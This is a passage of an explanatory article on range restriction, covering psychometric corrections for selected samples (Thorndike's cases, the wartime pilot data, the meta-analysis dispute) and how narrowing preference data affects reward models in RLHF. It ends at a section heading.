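# Restriction of range in preference data and its effect on reward models

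## Restricted samples and how reward models are trained

Range restriction occurs when a sample varies less on some variable than the population a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and other mental traits, have worked on this statistical problem since the early 1900s, mostly in connection with admission and hiring tests. A similar problem can arise with reward models, which are machine learning models meant to score an AI system's responses by how much people would like them. A reward model learns from a sample of human choices between responses, and the developers who collect that sample narrow it in several ways, often for good reasons.

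### The admissions example

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) opens with the example of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test that American graduate schools use in admissions. A school wants to know how well the GRE predicts performance among everyone who applies, but it has grades only for the students it admitted. Those students' GRE scores are higher on average than the applicants' scores and vary less. Among people with nearly the same GRE score, differences in grades come mostly from other things, such as motivation or health. The test therefore seems to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants.

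The applicants are the target population, meaning the group for which the conclusion should hold, and the admitted students are the restricted sample. Psychometricians measure the narrowing with the SD ratio, u, which is a variable's standard deviation in the restricted sample divided by its standard deviation in the target population. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among applicants and 6 among admitted students, u is 0.6. Some formulas use the inverse, U = 1/u. Ratios well below 1 are common. Across 425 studies of job performance from the US Employment Service, the average u for an intelligence test was 0.67, so the variance of scores among the workers was less than half of the variance among applicants. A sample can also vary more than the target population, for example because a researcher recruited only very high and very low scorers. This is called range enhancement,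 and it gives a u above 1.

Selection is direct when the school admits the applicants with the highest GRE scores. It is indirect when the school uses something else that correlates with the score, such as undergraduate grades and letters of recommendation. If an employer hires only high school graduates, few of the staff will come from the bottom fifth of the intelligence distribution, even if the employer never uses an intelligence test. Volunteering for a study can also cause indirect selection, since volunteers may differ from other people on many traits. Hunter and colleagues consider indirect selection by far the more common kind. All 515 validity studies in one US Department of Labor database tested people who already had the job or training place, so selection was indirect in every study.

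### Correlation and slope

Range restriction affects correlations and regression slopes differently. The slope is the average change in the outcome for each unit of the predictor. The correlation describes how tightly the cases cluster around the regression line, relative to how far they spread overall. If b is the slope, X the predictor and Y the outcome, the two are linked by

r = b × SD(X) / SD(Y)

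so the correlation r can fall while b stays the same.

*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates this with 5,000 simulated cases from a population in which a test and a performance measure correlate at 0.60. With both variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the slope is also 0.60. Keeping only the top half of the test scores doesn't change the cases at any remaining score, so the regression line stays the same. But the standard deviation drops to about 0.60 for test scores and only to about 0.88 for performance. Multiplying the slope by the ratio of these standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.88, or about 0.41. The correlation in the simulated sample was 0.398.

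Selection can also change the slope. When Dunbar and Linn kept the top half of cases on performance instead, the correlation fell to 0.412 and the regression line became flatter. The line also became flatter when they selected on a third variable that correlated at 0.90 with the test, even though a scatterplot of the remaining cases showed no obvious cut. (From the correlations they assumed, the slope in that case works out at about 0.53.) In general, the slope stays the same if selection depends only on the predictor and the true relationship is a straight line. It can change if selection depends on the outcome, or on a variable that contains information about the outcome that the predictor lacks. Measurement error in the predictor is enough to give another variable such information. A test score measures ability imperfectly, and an employer who selects on school grades selects on ability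 and not on the errors in the test. For this reason, Hunter and colleagues expect indirect selection to lower the slope in practically all real data.

Restriction can also make the better of two predictors look worse. In an example from Dunbar and Linn, the test used for selection correlates at 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and a second test correlates at 0.45. Among the top 30 percent on the selection test, those correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.33, respectively.

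### From human choices to a score

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on people's judgments. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write a formula for a good response. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer.

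One or more language models write several responses to each prompt in a collection, and these responses form the candidate set. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and each comparison becomes a preference pair, which consists of two responses and a label for the one the annotator preferred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical sizes of 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, four to eight responses per prompt and a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. Annotators often answer on a graded scale from "much better" to "much worse", but developers usually reduce each answer to a simple choice between the two responses before training.

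The reward model itself is usually a language model with an altered final layer, so that it takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

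P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose response A has a reward of 1.8 and response B has a reward of 0.6. The difference is 1.2 and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that A would win about 77 percent of such comparisons. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the difference stays the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that preference data can therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, not their absolute levels.

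Training consists of finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice the developer minimizes the negative log-likelihood,

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where the sum runs over all preference pairs. If the annotator chose A in the example above, the pair adds 0.26 to the loss. If the annotator chose B, it adds 1.46, and training pushes the two rewards toward each other more than three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart after a choice of A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The comparison is useful here because it connects reward models with the regression problems that psychometricians study.

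The connection is easiest to see in a simplified reward model that adds up a few features of a response, such as length and truthfulness, each multiplied by a weight. The difference in reward between A and B is then the sum of each weight times how much A and B differ on that feature. If the weight on length is 0.4 per hundred words and A is 300 words longer than B but otherwise equal, the difference in reward is 1.2, as above. If A and B are equally long, length drops out of the sum, and the pair provides no information about the weight on length. Real reward models have no explicit list of weights, but the same limitation applies.

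A reward model's weights are a kind of slope, but the share of test pairs on which it agrees with annotators behaves more like a correlation, because it depends on how much the responses in those pairs differ. Even a model with exactly the right weights will agree with annotators less often when two responses are close in quality than when one is clearly better. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the weights are right if it is low on a test set of close pairs or high on a test set of easy ones.

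Developers use a trained reward model's scores to train or steer another language model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler option is to sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy unchanged. Developers can also use the scores to create new training data. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 2 developers used the reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses to a prompt, then trained the policy on that pair.

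In all of these uses, the reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen. Its target population is the prompts users will send, the responses the policy will write and the people whose preferences the scores should reflect. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the reward as underdetermined wherever the training data do not cover, since the model still outputs a score there but the data do not determine what it should be.

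### Where selection enters

Most developers describe their data collection only briefly. The chip maker NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the company's public dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs in enough detail to follow the selection at each stage.

The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers sampled prompts across topics, complexity levels, and both programming and natural languages. They removed potentially unsafe material and limited the preceding conversation to 2,000 words. The ShareGPT prompts all date from before April 2023. Models were weaker then, and Wang and colleagues suspect that users asked easier questions, at least in languages other than English. In psychometric terms, the word limit selects directly on conversation length,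 while relying on shared conversations selects indirectly on whatever distinguishes the people who share them.

Seventeen language models wrote the responses, and each pair came from two different models. Many developers instead collect responses from the policy they are training or its close relatives. Lambert considers such "on-policy" data particularly important for effective training, because models have different habits and the reward model will have to score the habits of the policy being trained. However, responses from a single model may resemble one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends sampling from several models and at varying degrees of randomness, because preferences between similar responses are uninformative. Choosing the models is a form of indirect selection, because their habits limit how much the responses vary in length, tone and accuracy, even though developers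 do not select on these features. Admitting students by grades similarly narrows the spread of their GRE scores.

Developers then discard some of the pairs. NVIDIA's researchers collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even these were more than two points apart. They also excluded pairs with an average judgment near zero from reward model training. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in both training and evaluation, although they make up 26 percent of the annotations in the version it uses of MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI dropped ties when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, Anthropic left out the weakest preferences in its 2022 dataset, and Meta removed pairs with similar responses for Llama 3. Removing similar responses is range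 enhancement on the feature differences, whereas removing ties and weak preferences is selection on the outcome, which can move the regression line itself. The line need not become flatter, however, because the missing cases come from the middle of the preference scale and not from one end, as in Dunbar and Linn's simulation.

The annotators are also a selected group. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened candidates partly on whether their rankings agreed with the researchers'. Anthropic mainly recruited especially prolific US crowdworkers and did not filter them on agreement. NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Screening on agreement is direct selection on the preferences under study, while signing up for annotation work resembles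 volunteering and is indirect selection. Agreement between annotators in the NVIDIA data is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues attribute this to recruitment criteria, quality control and the removal of outlying judgments, so the figure is not an estimate of how much people in general agree.

When annotators write their own prompts, the questions they ask can be correlated with the answers they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than laypeople, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer those answers. A reward model trained only on the text may learn to score jargon highly for everyone who asks a medical question. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists as an open question whether the judgments of paid annotators carry over to end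 users at all.

Outsiders usually can't tell how severe range restriction is for a commercial reward model. Chalkidis examined public documentation for six families of language models and found few details on how developers select prompts, filter data or choose annotators. Most of the available information came from the earliest projects. An SD ratio compares a feature's spread in the training data with its spread in the target population, and developers rarely publish either figure. Anyone can calculate the first for an open dataset such as NVIDIA's, but the second depends on which users and which policy the reward model will serve.

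## How psychometricians correct correlations for selection

A correction for range restriction estimates a correlation in the target population from the correlation in the restricted sample and some information about the selection. Karl Pearson worked out the first formulas in 1903 for a paper on how natural selection changes the variability and correlation of organs. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947), a report on aircrew selection in the US Army Air Forces, set them out as numbered cases, and researchers still use this numbering. The cases differ mainly in which variable the selection was based on and what the researcher knows about it. All of the formulas concern two measurements of the same person, such as a test score and later job performance, so they need changes before they can be applied to preference data.

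### Selection on the predictor

Case II applies to direct selection on the predictor. It assumes that the relationship between predictor and outcome is a straight line over the whole range of scores, and that the outcome scatters around this line by the same amount at every score (constant error variance). Under these assumptions, selection on the predictor leaves both the line and the scatter unchanged.

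Let r be the correlation in the restricted sample, with standard deviations s(X) and s(Y), and let R, S(X) and S(Y) be the same quantities in the target population. Because the slope is the same in both groups,

R × S(Y) / S(X) = r × s(Y) / s(X)

and because the scatter is the same,

S(Y)² × (1 − R²) = s(Y)² × (1 − r²)

With U = S(X) / s(X), the slope equation becomes R × S(Y) = U × r × s(Y). The variance of the outcome in the population consists of the part that follows the line, R² × S(Y)², plus the scatter. Replacing both parts with their equivalents from the sample gives

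S(Y)² = s(Y)² × [1 + r² × (U² − 1)]

Dividing U × r × s(Y) by the square root of this expression leaves the Case II formula:

R = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Suppose a test and an outcome correlate at 0.50 among all applicants, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The regression line then accounts for 0.25 of the variance in the outcome, and the scatter around it accounts for 0.75. If selection halves the standard deviation of the test (u = 0.5), the test's variance falls to a quarter, and the line accounts for only 0.0625. The scatter is still 0.75, so the outcome's total variance is 0.8125. The correlation among the people selected is √(0.0625 / 0.8125), or about 0.28. The correction multiplies the unrounded value by U = 2, which gives 0.555, and divides by √(1 + 0.077 × 3), or 1.109, to recover the original 0.50.

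*Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?* (Johnson, Deary and Bouchard, 2017) points out that some researchers leave out the denominator. In this example, that would give 0.55. The denominator matters less when the correlation is small, and when the correlation is close to zero, the correction amounts to multiplying by U. This multiplies the sampling error too, so a corrected correlation needs a larger sample to be as precise as an uncorrected one. Thorndike's colleagues had no formula for the standard error of a corrected correlation, but Thorndike expected this error to be substantially larger than that of an ordinary correlation.

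Case I applies when a researcher knows how much the standard deviation of the outcome changed but not how much the predictor's did. The scatter equation alone then gives R. Thorndike rarely met this situation in practice.

Measurement error complicates even direct selection. People of low ability pass a cutoff only if error raises their scores, while very able people can pass even if error lowers theirs. Ability and error are therefore negatively correlated among those selected, although they are unrelated among applicants. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, this correlation is −0.47. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences, has no clear meaning in such a sample. The correction for range restriction therefore has to come before the correction for error in the predictor, which uses the predictor's reliability among applicants.

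Case II also works for range enhancement. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, note that comparing only extreme groups tends to inflate correlations. If scores are normally distributed and a researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters, the standard deviation rises by a factor of 1.36, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.62. With U = 1/1.36, the Case II formula brings it back to 0.50. They cite a review that accepted this use of the formula but found no study of extreme groups that had applied it. The sample also lacks the middle scores needed to check whether the relationship is linear there.

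### Pilots admitted regardless of their scores

Researchers can seldom check a correction, because they have no outcome data for the people who were rejected. The Army Air Forces created an exception in 1943. Applicants for aircrew training normally had to pass a qualifying examination and then a set of classification tests. Psychologists combined the classification test scores into a "pilot stanine", a score from 1 to 9 for aptitude as a pilot. As standards rose, men with low scores no longer entered training, so psychologists could not observe how they would have done.

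*The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) describes how the psychologists got permission to send one group into pilot training regardless of their scores. They wanted to test the assumptions behind their statistical corrections, and they thought laypeople would find actual results more convincing than calculations. About ten examining boards around the country offered applicants the chance to skip a preliminary college program and start flying sooner. The boards accepted volunteers who met the age limits and passed the physical examination, even if they had failed the qualifying examination, as about 42 percent had. The men took the classification tests, but the psychologists kept the stanines off their service records so that the flying schools would not know them. Of the 1,311 recruits, only about 20 percent finished advanced training and received their wings.

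Thorndike compared 1,036 of these men with the 136 among them who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. Those standards required a pass on the qualifying examination and a pilot stanine of 7. The table gives each measure's correlation with success in training.

| Measure | All 1,036 men | 136 qualified men |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
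| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

A psychologist who had data on only the 136 qualified men would have concluded that the stanine was a weak predictor and that Complex Coordination, a test of motor skill on an apparatus, was useless or slightly harmful. In the full group, Complex Coordination was about as good as most of the other tests. Arithmetic Reasoning was a much weaker predictor than Mechanical Principles in the full group but a much stronger one among the qualified men.

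With 136 cases, sampling error alone can move a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, so the value of −0.03 is not evidence of a truly negative relationship among the qualified men. Thorndike warned against relying on the exact values. But the drop from 0.40 is much too large to be chance. Part of it comes from the reduced range, and part from the way the stanine combines several tests. A man with poor coordination could reach a stanine of 7 only by doing well on other tests, so among the qualified men, poor coordination tended to go with other strengths that also predicted success.

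A milder cut changed the correlations less. Among everyone who passed the qualifying examination, whatever their stanine, DuBois reports a correlation with success of 0.35 for General Information, down from 0.46, and an unchanged 0.40 for Rudder Control. Scores on the qualifying examination correlated at 0.63 with General Information and at only 0.22 with Rudder Control. In general, tests more closely related to the examination lost more of their correlation with success.

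The pilot data also show how unreliable a correction can be after severe selection. Stanines had a standard deviation of about 2 in the full group. If it was about 0.8 among the 136 qualified men, which is plausible for scores between 7 and 9, then U is 2.5 and Case II raises the stanine's correlation from 0.18 to 0.42. This is still far below the 0.64 in the full group. By chance, the correlation among the qualified men could have been 0.28 instead, and the corrected value would then have been 0.59.

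### Selection on other measured variables

Case II can't correct the result for Complex Coordination, because the formula multiplies the sample correlation by a positive number. A negative correlation therefore stays negative and usually moves further from zero. With U = 1.5, −0.03 becomes about −0.045. The Air Forces selected on the stanine, not on this test alone, and a correction has to account for that.

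Case III does so for selection on a third variable, Z, that the researcher has measured. It assumes that the predictor X and the outcome Y each have a straight-line relationship with Z, and that selection on Z leaves these lines and the scatter around them unchanged. This includes the extent to which X and Y vary together among people with the same Z. Selection then reduces the covariance of X and Y only by reducing the variance of Z. To restore the covariance, the researcher adds back the missing part, which is the slope of X on Z times the slope of Y on Z times the lost variance of Z. In terms of correlations, with U now referring to Z, the formula is

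R(XY) = [r(XY) + r(XZ) × r(YZ) × (U² − 1)] / √([1 + r(XZ)² × (U² − 1)] × [1 + r(YZ)² × (U² − 1)])

The numerator is a sum, so the corrected correlation can have a different sign from the sample correlation. If Z is positively related to both the test and the outcome, the added term is positive and can outweigh a small negative correlation in the sample. Suppose Complex Coordination correlated at 0.30 with the stanine among the qualified men, and U for the stanine was 2.5. The stanine's correlation with success in this group was 0.18, so the numerator is −0.03 + 0.30 × 0.18 × 5.25, or 0.25, and the corrected correlation is 0.19. The values 0.30 and 2.5 are assumed for illustration. The corrected correlation has the right sign but is still too low.

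Case III requires the standard deviation of Z in both groups and Z's correlations with the predictor and the outcome. Thorndike gives a variant for researchers who know the correlation between Z and the predictor only in the full population. Even the statistics for this variant are hard to get unless an organization keeps good records. Admission officers and managers often weigh interviews, letters and impressions without scoring them, and Hunter and colleagues say researchers can rarely use Case III for this reason.

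Selection on several variables calls for the multivariate correction, which researchers usually credit to D. N. Lawley, who published on it in 1943. It extends the reasoning of Case III to any number of selection variables:

Population covariance of X and Y = sample covariance + b(X)ᵀ × D × b(Y)

Here b(X) and b(Y) are the weights from regressing X and Y on all the selection variables in the sample, and D is the selection variables' population covariance matrix minus their sample covariance matrix. Replacing Y with X in the formula gives the population variance of X, and replacing X with Y gives that of Y. Dividing the population covariance by the product of the two population standard deviations gives the corrected correlation. With one selection variable, the result is Case III. Like Case III, Lawley's correction adds terms to the sample covariance, so it can reverse the correlation's sign.

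The method requires linear relationships and constant scatter, but not normal distributions. It also requires the variances and covariances of all the selection variables in the unselected population. Armed forces have these data because they test every applicant and record their selection rules. Hunter and colleagues note that this information is rarely available elsewhere.

### Selection on an unmeasured variable

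Cases IV and V are attempts to manage without any data on the selection variable. In Case IV, which Hunter and colleagues developed, the researcher needs the predictor's standard deviation in both groups and the reliabilities of the predictor and the outcome. Since indirect selection does not act on the errors in the test, it reduces only the variance of the true scores, meaning the scores without measurement error. If ρ is the reliability of the test among applicants, the SD ratio for observed scores, u(X), and the one for true scores, u(T), have this relationship:

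u(X)² = ρ × u(T)² + (1 − ρ)

With a reliability of 0.80 and an observed ratio of 0.67, the ratio for true scores is 0.56, so the restriction was more severe on true scores than on observed scores. The researcher next corrects the sample correlation for measurement error, then applies the Case II formula with 1/u(T). Because an employer has to make decisions using test scores that contain error, the researcher finally multiplies the result by the square root of ρ.

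If the sample correlation is 0.25 and the outcome contains no measurement error, Case II corrects the correlation to 0.36 with these numbers, and Case IV corrects it to 0.48.

Case IV, however, assumes that whatever the employer selected on is related to performance only through the trait that the test measures. Suppose a company hires on the basis of interviews, and a researcher later gives its staff an intelligence test. The assumption holds if interview ratings predict performance only because they reflect intelligence, but not if the interviewers also noticed diligence or social skill and these help on the job. A researcher could test this with the interview ratings, but anyone who has the ratings and knows how they varied among applicants can use Case III instead. The assumption therefore can't be tested where Case IV is needed. Carretta and Ree say the assumption may be impossible to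 meet and report that researchers have largely stopped working on Case IV in favor of Case V.

Case V drops this assumption, but the researcher has to know how much the standard deviation of the outcome shrank as well. N. Dale Bryant and Satish Gokhale published the basic formula in 1972, and it received little attention until Le and colleagues adapted it in 2016:

R = r × u(X) × u(Y) + √([1 − u(X)²] × [1 − u(Y)²])

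The formula follows from the same reasoning as Case III. Selection on Z removed some variance from both X and Y, and the size of the covariance it removed is the square root of the product of these two losses. In the Case II example above, u(X) was 0.50 and u(Y) was 0.90, so the formula gives 0.125 + 0.375, which is 0.50. The version by Le and colleagues also adjusts for measurement error.

The losses of variance don't show whether the selection variable is related to the predictor and the outcome in the same way or in opposite ways. If the relationships are opposite, the researcher has to subtract the last term instead of adding it. Case V can therefore also reverse a correlation's sign, but only because the researcher has assumed the sign of that term. In Case III and Lawley's correction, the sign comes from data. Carretta and Ree advise against Case V for correlations close to zero, where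 this choice matters most. Employers also rarely know how much performance would vary among all applicants, because they never see the rejected ones at work.

| Method | Selection on | Information needed besides the sample correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Case II | The predictor | Predictor's SD in both groups |
| Case III | One other measured variable | That variable's SD in both groups, and its correlations with predictor and outcome |
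| Lawley | Several measured variables | Their variances and covariances in both groups, and their relationships with predictor and outcome in the sample |
| Case IV | An unmeasured variable | Predictor's SD in both groups, and the reliabilities of predictor and outcome |
| Case V | An unmeasured variable | SDs of predictor and outcome in both groups, the reliabilities, and the direction of selection |

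### How accurate the corrections are

The formulas have mostly done well in tests where their assumptions held. Held and Foley (1994), whose work Carretta and Ree summarize, started with a complete group and selected smaller and smaller parts of it, down to the top 10 percent. The correlation between aptitude scores and performance fell steadily, but at every step the corrected value was closer than the uncorrected one to the correlation in the complete group. A 1981 review of more than 700 validity studies recommended routinely reporting corrected correlations next to uncorrected ones, and described even the corrected values as somewhat low.

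However, most tests of this kind use simulated data with normal distributions and direct selection. Gross and Fleischman examined in 1983 what happens when the assumptions about the distribution and the selection are both wrong, and Johnson and colleagues list their study among those that found bias remaining after correction. Case II doesn't strictly require normal distributions, but the straight-line relationships and constant scatter it assumes are less likely without them.

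The wartime psychologists faced a violation of this kind because their outcome was only whether a man graduated, and they estimated correlations as if an underlying flying skill had a normal distribution. If that skill was normally distributed among all applicants, it could not also be normally distributed among the men selected for it. Thorndike reports a check on artificial data with a true correlation of 0.50, in which Case II always gave values that were too low. The largest shortfall was 20 percent, when 60 percent of applicants were disqualified and the graduation rate was 90 percent. Real data did not show the same pattern. In 20 pilot classes with about 137,000 men, the median correlation was 0.41 before correction and 0.52 after it. Another method, which estimates the regression line directly from the graduation rates at different stanines, gave 0.50. For navigators the two methods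 gave 0.61 and 0.59, and for bombardiers 0.28 and 0.32. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that either method was right, since both assume a normal distribution in the full population.

One possible reason for the discrepancy was the choice of standard deviation for that population. The psychologists used a theoretical value, but the stanines of the men tested each month often varied less than that. Overestimating the standard deviation makes U too large and the corrected correlation too high. Researchers also disagree about which population to use. Diane Damos argued in 1996 that uncorrected correlations are usually the most accurate for pilot selection, because airlines never test a completely unselected population. Carretta and Ree reply that the right comparison is with the people who apply and take the test, not with the general public. This seems correct insofar as the employer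 wants to know how well the test works on applicants, and it means that the standard deviation should not come from the general population.

No formula can correct a correlation if selection changes what the outcome measures. Thorndike suspected that this had happened in flight training. The flying schools were under pressure to keep eliminating a fixed share of trainees, even as the trainees got better, so decisions about who had to leave depended less on proficiency and more on other considerations. A correlation from such a class is based on a different standard of success from the one that would apply if everybody were admitted.

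Johnson and colleagues report the most pessimistic results, which come from real people and unusually good data on the full population. In 1947, nearly all Scottish schoolchildren born in 1936 took the same intelligence test. Researchers followed 1,208 of them more closely, choosing them by date of birth so the group was close to a random sample. At age 77, 171 of them took part in a new study. As children, these participants had scored much higher on intelligence tests than the survivors who did not take part. Johnson and colleagues calculated correlations among the childhood measures for the 171 participants, corrected them, and compared them with the correlations for the whole sample.

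None of the methods reproduced the original correlations exactly, and some were far off. One of the two intelligence tests had almost the same standard deviation among participants as in the full sample, even though its mean was much higher. Methods that infer the severity of selection from the standard deviation therefore had little information to use, and every corrected correlation for this test was too low. For the other test, some were too high and others too low. Scores on both tests were slightly skewed, but not enough to have worried most researchers.

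To see whether this was typical, Johnson and colleagues used data from 436 participants in a Minnesota twin study who had taken 42 ability tests. They drew two subsamples that favored people with higher intelligence scores, roughly as participation had in Scotland, and used them to estimate the correlations in the full group. Case II estimates were off by more than 10 percent in 68 percent of comparisons, and by more than 20 percent in 47 percent. For Case IV, the shares were 90 and 72 percent. Case V produced no estimate slightly more than half the time, mainly because the standard deviation was larger in the subsample than in the full group, which puts a negative number under the square root.

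These figures probably make the formulas look worse than they are. Many of the correlations were between ability tests and personality scales and were close to zero, where an estimate of 0.06 for a true correlation of 0.05 counts as a 20 percent error. Selection was also mild enough that about two thirds of the correlations were higher in the subsamples than in the full group, so much of the difference the formulas were supposed to remove was due to chance, which they can't correct. The results are still a good reason not to correct automatically whenever a sample looks selective, since under mild selection the correction may add more error than it removes.

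Johnson and colleagues recommend trying maximum likelihood estimation first, a general method for incomplete data. It finds the population values that would make the observed data most probable, usually assuming a normal distribution. It did slightly better than Case II overall, though its estimates were still off by more than 10 percent in 73 percent of comparisons. The method assumes that data are "missing at random", which despite its name allows for selection. It means that, given the recorded variables, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. If a school selects only on recorded test scores, the grades of rejected applicants are missing at random, but they aren't if the school also selects on something unrecorded that predicts grades.

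### The dispute over overcorrection

Even a correct formula gives a wrong answer if the SD ratio is wrong, and this has led to a long dispute in personnel psychology. Meta-analyses in that field combine hundreds of studies to estimate the validity of hiring methods, which is their correlation with job performance. Most of the studies report the spread of scores only for the people hired, so meta-analysts take SD ratios from the studies that have them and apply the average to the rest.

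Hunter and colleagues argued in 2006 that meta-analysts had underestimated validities by using Case II when selection was nearly always indirect. They applied Case IV to the US Employment Service data and estimated that earlier work had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent.

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued the opposite in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They mainly criticized the SD ratios that researchers put into the Case IV formula, rather than the formula itself. They distinguished between predictive studies, which test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired, and concurrent studies, which test people who already have the job. In a predictive study the employer may have selected directly on the test, and restriction can be severe, whereas in a concurrent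 study it can only be indirect. But normally only predictive studies include the applicants' standard deviation, so meta-analysts take the SD ratios from predictive studies and apply them to concurrent ones.

A European meta-analysis of intelligence tests covered 120 studies but had estimates of U for only 20 of them, with an average of 1.61. Correcting all 120 for this amount of restriction, and for errors in the measurement of performance, raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. About 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. The researchers inferred some of the values of U from the share of applicants hired, as if employers had selected on the test alone. This assumption can overstate U. A group of 174 American colleges made offers to 62 percent of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 for SAT scores if the SAT were the only criterion, but the actual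 average was 1.2.

Indirect selection has a much smaller effect on the spread of test scores than direct selection does. If the selection variable Z correlates at R(XZ) with the test among applicants, then for a perfectly reliable test

u(X)² = 1 − R(XZ)² × (1 − u(Z)²)

An employer who hires the top half on Z reduces the standard deviation of Z to 0.60 of its value among all applicants. If Z and the test correlate at 0.50, the standard deviation of the test falls only to 0.92. Even if everyone hired had the same value of Z, the test's standard deviation would still be 0.87. Sackett and colleagues looked for correlations between different types of hiring methods and found none higher than about 0.50. They conclude that indirect selection rarely reduces the standard deviation by more than 10 percent, and that errors in the test make the reduction smaller still.

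This casts doubt on the average ratio of 0.67 in the Employment Service data. For a test with a reliability of 0.80, Sackett and colleagues calculate that a ratio this low would require a selection variable that correlates at 0.90 with the test and an employer who hires one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that nearly all the employers in the database selected so strictly on something so similar to the test. The original researcher had no data on applicants and used workers pooled across all jobs instead. According to a later study, applicants for a particular job vary about 10 percent less on average than the whole workforce. Another 264 studies from the same testing program gave an average ratio of 0.94.

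The choice between these ratios matters more than the choice of formula. In the example above, Case IV corrects a sample correlation of 0.25 to 0.48 with a ratio of 0.67, but to 0.27 with a ratio of 0.94.

Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving concurrent studies uncorrected without credible information about the restriction, because the underestimate is likely to be small and a bad correction could produce a large overestimate. Their revised validities are mostly 0.10 to 0.20 lower than the earlier ones. Most methods that ranked high before still do, but structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, now rank first.

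In 2023, Oh and colleagues objected to the article, which they read as advice against correcting concurrent studies in general. They described settings in which indirect selection would restrict scores substantially. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists and consider such settings uncommon.

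The argument from small correlations is weaker when employers combine several methods, as they often do, because a combination can correlate more highly with ability than any of its parts. Three methods that each correlate at 0.50 with a test and at 0.30 with one another have a sum that correlates at 0.68 with the test. Hiring the top half on this sum would reduce the test's standard deviation to 0.84, and hiring the top tenth would reduce it to 0.78. Both reductions are well above 10 percent but much smaller than the 33 percent that a ratio of 0.67 implies. On balance, the evidence favors Sackett and colleagues on the Employment Service data, but making no correction probably leaves some validities too low. The size of the error depends on how employers chose the people whom researchers later tested, which most of the original studies do not report.

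## What a narrow sample does to a reward model's learned weights

The psychometric formulas correct correlations, but a reward model's weights are slopes. Selecting data on a predictor does not change its slope if the relationship is linear. The same holds for preference data if the Bradley–Terry model is correctly specified, meaning that some set of weights reproduces the true choice probabilities. The analogy with admission tests is therefore limited, because little variation in length does not by itself cause a reward model to give length too little weight.

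Suppose the true weight on length is 0.4 per hundred words. Annotators then choose the longer response about 60 percent of the time among pairs that differ by 100 words and are otherwise equal. Collecting only pairs of similar length changes how many pairs have each length difference, but not this percentage. The weight that makes the observed choices most probable is therefore 0.4 in both narrow and wide samples, apart from sampling error.

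Statisticians call this covariate shift, when the inputs are distributed differently in training and in use but the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that when the model is correctly specified, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood on the training sample by more than a constant factor. Their result covers logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed list of features.

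The last step of a real reward model is fairly close to this description. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the usual kind multiplies the numbers in a language model's hidden representation of the prompt and response by a list of weights and adds up the results. But these numbers aren't labelled features such as length, and training changes them along with the weights. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call linear reward a strong assumption and consider most classical error bounds too loose to be practical for deep networks. Calculations with a few named features show the direction of an effect and what increases it, but they can't predict the error of a particular reward model.

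### Lost precision

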